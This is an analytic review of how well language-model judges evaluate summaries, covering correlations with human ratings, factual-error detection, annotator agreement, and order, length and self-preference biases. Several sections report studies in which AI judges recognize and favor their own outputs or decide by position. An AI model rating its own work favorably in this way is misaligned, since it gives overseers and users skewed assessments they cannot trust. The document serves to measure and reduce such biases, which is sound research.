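On news, the best judges beat every metric. On fluency, all six judge designs scored between 0.69 and 0.77, while the best metric scored 0.53. On papers, SummaC, a program that checks whether one text follows from another, scored 0.70 on accuracy, well above any judge. On Reddit posts, no metric or judge scored above 0.38 on any quality.

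These figures are weak evidence about selection, because most seem to be based on rankings of systems. Nguyen and colleagues don't state how they grouped the summaries, but the values for papers and reports are consistent with rankings of the 12 systems that wrote the summaries. The values for patents mostly differ by multiples of 0.2, as they would if only five systems were ranked. For Reddit posts, very small correlations are statistically significant, so those calculations must pool thousands of summaries. Two of the news datasets contain only one summary per article, so they can't be used to test selection.

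The Dale–Chall readability formula was the best metric for coverage on the SummEval news articles, at 0.60, even though it measures only sentence length and unfamiliar words, without using the article. It can detect a difference in style between good and bad systems, but it can't show which of two summaries leaves out the main point.

*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) used the same news summaries but calculated a correlation for each article and averaged the results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the average over four qualities was 0.32. The same model averages 0.58 over those qualities in Nguyen and colleagues' results, even though their type of rank correlation usually gives lower numbers. The prompts differed, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the summaries were grouped. Under the normal model used earlier,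 0.32 corresponds to about 60% accuracy on pairs.

Lawrence and colleagues raised it to 0.45, or about 65% accuracy, by changing how the judge scores. The model first writes five summaries of the article, from the worst it can produce to the best. It then compares each candidate with all five, and the system turns the probabilities of "better", "worse" and "similar" into a score. This avoids most ties but requires five extra summaries per document for each quality being judged.

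#### Long documents

The judges' near-zero correlations for coverage of government reports suggest that they do poorly on long documents. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit at about 27,000 words, the average length they give for the papers and reports, but their figures seem to count characters. They give an average of 2,160 words for the SummEval articles, while *UniSumEval* gives 408. If the same ratio applies, the papers and reports average about 5,000 words, and the judges were failing on documents of ordinary length.

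The evidence is more limited than the table suggests, since it comes from 17 papers and 17 reports. With 12 systems to rank, a judge that scored at random would often get a correlation of 0.2 or -0.2. The judges were also small models from around 2024, and newer models handle long inputs better.

#### Single judges and panels

Across 16 combinations of dataset and quality, the majority vote did better than Linkbricks alone on eight, worse on six and the same on two, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that panels consistently beat single judges. The vote also required three models instead of one, and a user without ratings could reasonably have guessed that the largest model was the best single judge.

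Their most striking result for panels is a correlation of 1.00 with the human ratings of accuracy on patents. They list this as an improvement of 1.00 over the metrics, but ROUGE-1 had reached 0.80. The comparison counts that 0.80 as zero because it was not statistically significant with so few systems. In a ranking of five systems, one pair in the wrong order lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.80.

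### What the 89% preference for revised summaries measures

The 89% preference for summaries revised by LLM-ReSum comes from three graduate students, who compared first drafts with revised versions for 90 documents, 30 each from news, scientific papers and patents. The researchers discarded one submission, which left 89 documents and 267 judgments. The results table, however, refers to 29 raters rather than three.

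It is unclear which summaries were eligible for the human comparison. Nguyen and colleagues write that they chose the documents at random, but most first drafts passed without a rewrite. The gains in accuracy ratings for CNN articles (0.5% over all summaries, 32.8% among those that failed at first) imply that the loop changed only about 2% of the summaries. At that rate, a random sample of 90 documents would contain about two revised summaries. Raters preferred the revised version in 89% of comparisons, which would be impossible if nearly all the pairs were identical, so they must mostly have seen summaries that had changed.

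The 89% therefore describes how people liked rewritten summaries, and the benefit would be much smaller for the loop's typical output. The comparison also didn't test selection, because the raters compared a first draft with a final version and never checked whether the judge had picked the best of several drafts.

### Current models as writers and judges

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as both summarizers and judges. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 each summarized Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws. Crowd workers saw each source with six unlabeled summaries, one by a person and five by the models. They rated each summary's informativeness (close to coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness from 1 to 5, then ranked all six. The researchers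 collected three sets of human ratings for each of 1,820 documents. The five models judged summaries of 11,499 documents in the same way, and the main results exclude each model's ratings and rankings of its own summaries.

People and judges both preferred the human summaries to the models'. The crowd chose the human summary in 66% to 90% of pairwise comparisons and the judges chose it in 70% to 95%, depending on the model and dataset. Because models may have seen the published human summaries in training, Liu and colleagues also paid people to write 120 new ones, and the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

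The judges' ratings show where the models did best. A positive number means that the judges rated the human summaries higher:

| Writing model | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.38 | +0.49 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.42 | +0.41 | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.5 | +0.31 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
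| Kimi K2.5 | +0.47 | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

The judges favored model-written summaries over human ones only on coherence and conciseness, and only for some models. People had similar preferences, rating summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 higher than the human ones on coherence. On this evidence, current judges don't overrate fluent writing more than readers do, at least when they aren't judging their own summaries. Including each model's judgments of its own summaries shrank the lead of the human-written ones.

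#### Agreement on summaries of the same document

Liu and colleagues also checked how often each judge agreed with the majority of the crowd about pairs of summaries of the same document, which is the figure a selector needs. Six summaries make 15 pairs:

| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
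| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 73.4% | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 77.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 71.5% | 72.2% |

A selector would probably do somewhat worse than this. Five of the 15 pairs include the human summary, which was easier to pick out because it was usually better, while a selector normally chooses among model summaries only. If each judge got all five of those pairs right, agreement on faithfulness for the other ten would be 74% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Gemini. The true figures should lie between these and the ones in the table. With two candidates, accuracy of 74% to 82.5% would capture roughly half to two thirds of the headroom if the judge were equally accurate whether the summaries were close in quality or far apart.

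The figures for faithfulness may also include some agreement about other qualities. Two summaries often get the same rating on a five-point scale, and Liu and colleagues broke such ties using the overall rankings. A judge and a reader who both preferred the more informative of two equally faithful summaries would then count as agreeing on faithfulness. Breaking ties with an overall ranking is still a sensible way to select summaries, since it works better than choosing at random if the judge's overall preference is any good.

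Agreement was slightly higher in a comparison outside ordinary summarization. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which tests how well models understand very short video dramas, people and a GPT judge agreed on 88.5% of 500 pairs of outputs from two systems. In a smaller set of 50 pairs, they agreed on 43 and never preferred opposite systems in the other seven.

### Finding factual errors

Many studies of faithfulness don't compare pairs. They ask a judge whether a single summary is faithful, and then report balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the judge accepts a faithful summary and how often it rejects an unfaithful one. Balanced accuracy converts directly into selection accuracy. Given one faithful and one unfaithful summary, with ties broken at random, the judge picks the faithful one with probability

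½ × (share of faithful summaries accepted + share of unfaithful ones rejected)

which is the balanced accuracy itself, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for the candidates in the pool. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds therefore picks the faithful summary 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets there by preferring the faithful summary outright in 64% of pairs and winning half of the 32% that tie.

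Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three open models on SummaC, a collection of six datasets with labels for factual consistency (the SummaC program mentioned above comes from the same researchers). Each model judged every summary three times with the same prompt:

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness turned off | Agreement between runs (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
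| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 0.79 |

The last column is Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Llama often contradicted its own verdicts. Turning off randomness makes a judge repeat its verdicts, but it slightly lowered accuracy. Taking a vote over three runs raised accuracy by one to three points. The choice of model mattered far more, with a gap of 20 points between a 2024 model and a smaller one from 2025. Claims from 2023 that language models are much worse than people at judging summaries concern even older models, so they are now of little use to a developer assessing a current judge.

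Checking each sentence separately shows readers where an error is, but it gives the judge more chances to be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3 32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. If these disagreements were independent, Qwen would disagree with the annotator on at least one sentence in 41% to 54% of five-sentence summaries.

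#### Judges that report too many or too few errors

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short selling points that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions, such as a nearby shopping mall. A travel site needs about ten of these per hotel and can rank them, so this is close to a real selection task. Two crowd workers checked each of 496 selling points for errors, and three models did the same.

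GPT-4o marked 556 errors, compared with 320 and 315 in the two sets of human annotations, and often gave nonsensical reasons. The reasoning model o3-mini marked very few errors, but those were accurate. Gemma 3 came closest to the human mix of error types, though it marked only 178 errors and missed many claims that the description didn't cover. Telling the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct selling point, made them mark more errors.

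Missed errors and false alarms can harm selection about equally. Suppose one summary in a pair has an error and the other doesn't, and ties are broken at random. A cautious judge that catches 20% of errors and never raises a false alarm picks the better summary 60% of the time, because most pairs tie. A suspicious judge that catches 90% of errors but also flags 60% of clean summaries picks the better one 65% of the time. The two judges report very different numbers of errors but select almost equally well. If they were instead used to reject every summary with a reported error, the suspicious judge would discard most of the clean summaries, and the cautious one would let most of the errors through.

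Simple methods did well on this task. On a separate set of 120 texts, each with about 20 human judgments, the share of a text's words that also appeared in the description correlated at 0.63 with the share of people who saw no error. A recent model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another reached 0.67, while an older model of the same kind reached only 0.08. These correlations are across hotels, so they don't show how well the methods would choose among texts for one hotel. Word overlap should work less well for summaries that paraphrase more.

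### How far people agree with one another

The hotel study also found serious problems with the human annotations. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, while Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. Experts reviewed 60 of the errors that the workers had marked and found that 32 were not errors. The workers seem to have marked statements that they couldn't quickly find in a long description. GPT-4o therefore reported more errors than people who were already reporting too many.

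Trained or carefully chosen raters agree with one another more. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that the experts in SummEval agreed with one another at an α of 0.80 on factual consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. Crowd workers agreed with one another at about 0.5 on each quality, but their agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.25. Qwen3 32B's agreement with the experts on consistency was 0.73, nearly as high as the experts' agreement with one another and much higher than the crowd workers' agreement with them.

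People agree less about summaries of longer documents. In *UniSumEval*, three people checked each summary sentence for factual errors, and their average agreement (α) was 0.71 for four kinds of short text and 0.49 for five kinds of long text. It was lowest for medical papers (0.42) and interviews (0.43). The system highlighted relevant passages for the raters and showed them a model's verdict with its reasons. This probably raised their agreement and may have pulled their labels toward a model's judgments, although the study included attention checks to catch people who simply accepted the verdict.

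The crowd workers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* were more consistent, with α between 0.72 and 0.78 on faithfulness and between 0.70 and 0.84 on the other qualities. Liu and colleagues admitted only 167 of 787 applicants, requiring their ratings of 20 trial documents to be close to those of experts. They also excluded workers whose ratings later drifted away from the rest. The judges therefore agreed about 80% of the time with a selected group of readers, and might have agreed less often with other readers.

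Errors in human ratings blur any measure of a judge's accuracy. If people pick the better summary with probability *h*, a judge does so with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)

If people pick the better summary 90% of the time (*h* = 0.90), a judge that agrees with them 82.5% of the time is right 91% of the time, provided its mistakes are independent of theirs. If it repeats every mistake they make, perhaps because both favor confident writing, it is right only 72.5% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case applies, and a judge that agrees with people more than 90% of the time isn't necessarily better.

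People and model judges may also disagree because they use different definitions of faithfulness. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, human-written news stories about scientific papers scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.74 for model-written ones. The human writers had added background that was true but absent from the paper, and their stories' scores rose when the check could also use the web. A selector that checks only against the source would reject such additions, which is right for a legal summary but may not be what readers of science news want.

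A developer can measure selection accuracy directly by having several people choose between pairs of real candidate summaries and comparing their choices with the judge's. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With ten pairs, as in the check by Fang and colleagues, the margin is at least 25 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good judge from random guessing.

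## Tests for bias toward a judge's own writing, order and length

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can still make most of its mistakes in one direction, such as by favoring its own summaries, the summary in a certain position, or the longer of two. A single accuracy figure can hide these biases, so researchers test for each one separately.

### Telling self-preference from a better summary

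A judge that prefers its own summaries may be right to do so. Suppose that people and a judge give these average ratings on a five-point scale:

| Summaries | Judge | People | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Another model's | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The judge rates its own summaries 0.5 higher than the other model's, but people also prefer them, by 0.3. It overrates its own by 0.4, but it is generous to the other model too. Self-preference is what remains after allowing for both quality and generosity:

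self-preference = (overrating of own summaries) − (overrating of others' summaries)

This gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, less than half of the gap that a developer without human ratings would see.

The calculation can still mislead if the judge can't tell good summaries from bad. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, studied short descriptions of what a piece of program code does. Five models and the original developers wrote the descriptions, and three people rated each one. These are the results for content on Java code:

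| Written by | People's rating | Overrated by CodeLlama 7B | Overrated by GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 1.14 | 0.63 |
| Developers | 2.97 | 1.03 | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | −0.68 | 0.13 |

CodeLlama 7B gave almost every summary a 4, so it overrated poor summaries, including its own by 1.14 points, and underrated good ones. The formula for self-preference therefore gives 1.82 when its summaries are compared with GPT-4-turbo's, but only 0.11 when they are compared with the developers' summaries, which were about as poor as its own. For this reason, Crupi and colleagues decline to call the 1.14 points self-bias. They find no self-bias in GPT-4-turbo either, but its own summaries already had a human rating of 4.68 out of 5, so it could have overrated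 them by at most 0.32.

A benchmark in English and Chinese suggests that the direction of the bias varies by model. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), four models summarized 150 documents in each language and rated the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other three judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. This measure corresponds to the 0.4 in the first table, with other models in place of people, so it doesn't correct for how generously each judge rates summaries overall. The same pattern would appear without any self-preference if Claude were lenient with all summaries and Llama were strict. The benchmark's human ratings of the same summaries would have allowed a better test.

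### Self-recognition and self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on self-preference in summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw pairs made up of its own summary and one from another source, with the sources hidden. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own.

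GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and the other two models did better than chance overall. All three also tended to prefer their own summaries, which can be shown without human ratings. If two models agreed about quality, their probabilities of preferring their own summary to the other's would add up to 1, but the sum was higher for every pair. This shows that the judges disagree in their own favor, but not which one is wrong. Each model may write the kind of summary it rates highly.

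Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it in a nearly straight line. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths, fell on the same line. The researchers also found that training had not made the models better writers, since judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training.

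The correlation may mean that recognizing its own text causes a model to prefer it, but the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove this. A model trained to pick its own text from a pair may also keep picking it when asked a different question.

### How much survives a stricter control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a simpler explanation for much of the measured bias. A model that wrote a poor answer to a difficult question may also be poor at judging answers to it. If it then guesses, half of its votes go to its own poor answer, and earlier tests counted those votes as self-preference. Their control has three steps:

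1. Find cases where the judge's own output is worse than a competing text, according to an independent label.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own output anyway.
3. Replace that output with one from a different model that also lost to the same text, and record the probability again.

Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. Across four reproduced studies and 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

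For news summaries, nothing was left. The middle column here follows from the other two:

| Judge and articles | Vote for its own losing summary | Vote for another model's losing summary | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

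The values in the first column are close to chance. The negative differences don't establish that the judges are biased against their own summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries lost, and the judges voted for other models' losing summaries about two thirds of the time, so they often disagreed with GPT-5 about quality. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's also came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and may have lost by less than GPT-4's own. The samples were small, with 59 to 173 losing summaries per row. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future tests.

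With the control applied, some larger models still clearly favored their own output on other tasks. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

Tests of newer models have had mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality from 20 models and found that several of the most capable models favored their own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equal, and human experts agreed with their decisions in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal.

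*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference using material with no writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated every set from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen it. GPT-5.5 rated its own sets 0.86 points higher than the others, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Average self-preference was 0.003 after the researchers adjusted for each set's quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same score.

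Familiar wording could explain why the bias persisted in one study and disappeared in the other, since only the first used text the models had written. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, and neither involved summaries.

### Order, and resemblance to human writing

Order bias is easy to measure by showing a judge the same two summaries again in reverse order. In the 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so Llama 2's choice depended on the content in only about one pair in nine.

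If a system always lists the same model's summary first, order bias becomes a bias toward that model. Suppose a judge picks whichever summary comes first in 25% of pairs and splits the other 75% evenly between the two models. The model listed first then wins 25% + 37.5%, or 62.5%, of the time. At Llama 2's rate of 89%, it would win 94.5% of the time.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested when the order of summaries matters most. Nine small models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, chose between a human-written summary and a machine-written one in more than 94,000 judgments. Every pair appeared in both orders. The researchers measured the overlap in words and phrases between the two summaries by averaging ROUGE and BLEU scores. To widen the range of overlap, they also had models rephrase the human summaries.

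The judges chose the machine-written summary more often when it had less in common with the human one. This held for every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, and even when a 1-billion-parameter model had written the summary. As the overlap grew, the judges' choices depended more on order, with smaller models tending to choose the first summary and larger ones the last. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap.

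The experiment measures a preference for machine writing in general, since the judge had usually not written the summary. It also has no human ratings. Half of the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, whose human summaries people have rated poorly in other studies, so the judges may often have been right to prefer the machine summaries. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the larger judges usually preferred human summaries on other kinds of documents.

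A reference-free system has no human-written candidate, so the result about order is more useful. A judge is most likely to decide by position when two candidates share most of their wording, as candidates from a single model often do. Similar summaries can still differ in quality, as candidates A and C in the bridge story show.

### Length

Length bias is hard to separate from coverage, because a longer summary has room for more of the main points. The test is whether the judge prefers longer summaries more often than people do. When the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries with versions that people had improved by shortening, it preferred the longer originals about 14 percentage points more often than people did.

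That was a trained reward model from 2020, and prompted judges don't always behave the same way. The judge used by Ri and colleagues tended to choose slightly shorter summaries. In the code study, GPT-4-turbo's average conciseness ratings were within 0.4 points of people's for every writer, and GPT-3.5-turbo's were 0.6 to 1.1 points lower than people's, so neither judge overlooked wordiness on average. Length also affects people's judgments. Their preference for SummQ's summaries weakened when those summaries were shortened.

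Telling the judge to reward conciseness may not reliably correct a length bias. In the code study, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people on Java summaries (Krippendorff's α) was 0.40 for conciseness and 0.58 for content. People also agreed less with one another about conciseness than about content.

### What the usual remedies remove

**Hiding who wrote each summary** removes the effect of labels, which can be large. When Chae and colleagues described a set of story ingredients as the judge's "own selection", its scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on the seven-point scale than when they attributed it to another language model. This held for all ten judges, whether or not the label was true. In the earlier news experiment, swapping the labels on XSum summaries made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer whichever summary carried their own label, but the labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail. Hiding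 names doesn't hide style, and GPT-4's 73.5% recognition rate was for summaries without names. Having a model paraphrase every candidate might disguise the style but could also introduce errors.

Showing the candidates in one random order per document is enough to stop any of them from benefiting consistently from its position. Running both orders takes twice as many judge calls and doesn't improve accuracy if the system breaks ties at random. Suppose swapping the order changes a judge's choice on 25% of pairs, and the judge is right on 80% of the others. With one random order, it is right on half of the first group (12.5% of all pairs) and 80% of the second (60% of all pairs), or 72.5% overall. Running both orders and breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy.

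A second run with the order reversed is more useful if the system handles ties better, such as by passing them to another judge. The system can also average the judge's probabilities over both orders, since a judge may be 90% confident in one order and only 55% in the other. When all the candidates are in one prompt, reversing the list leaves the middle one in the same position. Rotating the list so that each candidate appears once in every position takes as many prompts as there are candidates.

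**Excluding each model from judging its own summary**, as Liu and colleagues did, removes direct self-preference but not any preference for related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels whose judges never score their own output, cites earlier findings that judges favor models that belong to the same family or behave similarly. Exclusion can also remove the best judge from the panel. In the bilingual benchmark, skill at summarizing correlated with skill at judging at 0.71, although this figure comes from only four models in two languages.

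Excluding each model's rating of its own summary can create a new bias. For example, three models might each write a summary worth 4 points and rate the other two. Two models rate accurately, but the third rates everything 0.6 too low. The strict model's summary gets two accurate ratings and averages 4.0. The other summaries each get one accurate rating and one strict rating, and average 3.7. The strict model wins every time because it never rates its own summary. Adjusting for each judge's usual strictness before averaging would prevent this, as would using a judge that wrote none of the candidates.

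Averaging scores across a panel of judges dilutes each judge's preference for its own writing. If three models each write a summary and score their own 0.3 points too high, the average for every summary rises by 0.1 and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change when the biases differ. If one model scores its own summary 0.3 points too high and another scores its own 0.3 too low, the gap between their averages shifts by 0.2 points.

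Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested a panel on image captions. For each of 12 models, they measured how much higher it rated its own captions than the other judges did, after adjusting for general leniency. All 12 rated their own captions higher than the average judge did, by a mean of 1.46 standard deviations. With a panel of five models as the judge, the mean fell to 0.06. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone, but the researchers needed thousands of human ratings to set its weights. They also found that models built on Qwen tended to favor one another, so a panel of related models would probably keep more of the bias. The earlier results on shared errors suggest that a panel also keeps any other biases its members share.

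**Length limits** reduce the advantage of long summaries but don't affect style, order or accuracy. Fang and colleagues' 2026 study included human summaries only if they had 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100, but the preference for machine writing remained. In the bridge story, a limit of 30 to 35 words would exclude B, which has 12, but keep A and C, even though C contains a false statement. A strict limit may also exclude a longer summary that is better because it covers more.

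Changing how the judge reaches its verdict has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models.

### When the judge also wrote a candidate

Self-preference can affect the choice only when the judge's model wrote some of the candidates but not all of them. If it wrote them all, self-preference applies to each equally, but order and length can still bias the choice, and the judge may overlook the kinds of false statement that it tends to write.

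Suppose that a judge chooses between its own summary and another model's. It is right 80% of the time when its own is better but only 60% when the other is. What this does to the system depends on how good a writer the judge is:

| Documents where the judge's own summary is better | How often the judge picks its own | How often it picks the better summary |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
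| 70% | 68% | 74% |

Self-preference helps when the judge's model is the stronger writer, because it favors the better model by default. When the judge's model is the weaker writer, the system is right less often than if it always chose the other model, which would be right 70% of the time. A judge that underrates its own summaries has the opposite effect.

Order and length biases can strengthen or mask self-preference. If the judge's model tends to write longer summaries, a preference for length will look like self-preference, and a length limit will remove part of the apparent self-preference. If the system also lists the judge's own summary in the position the judge favors, the two advantages add up.

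If a judge is 80% accurate on one kind of pair and 60% accurate on the other, testing it on equal numbers of both gives an overall accuracy of 70%, which does not show the bias. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind would show it. With 100 human-labeled pairs of each kind, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is small enough to detect a bias of this size but not one half as large.
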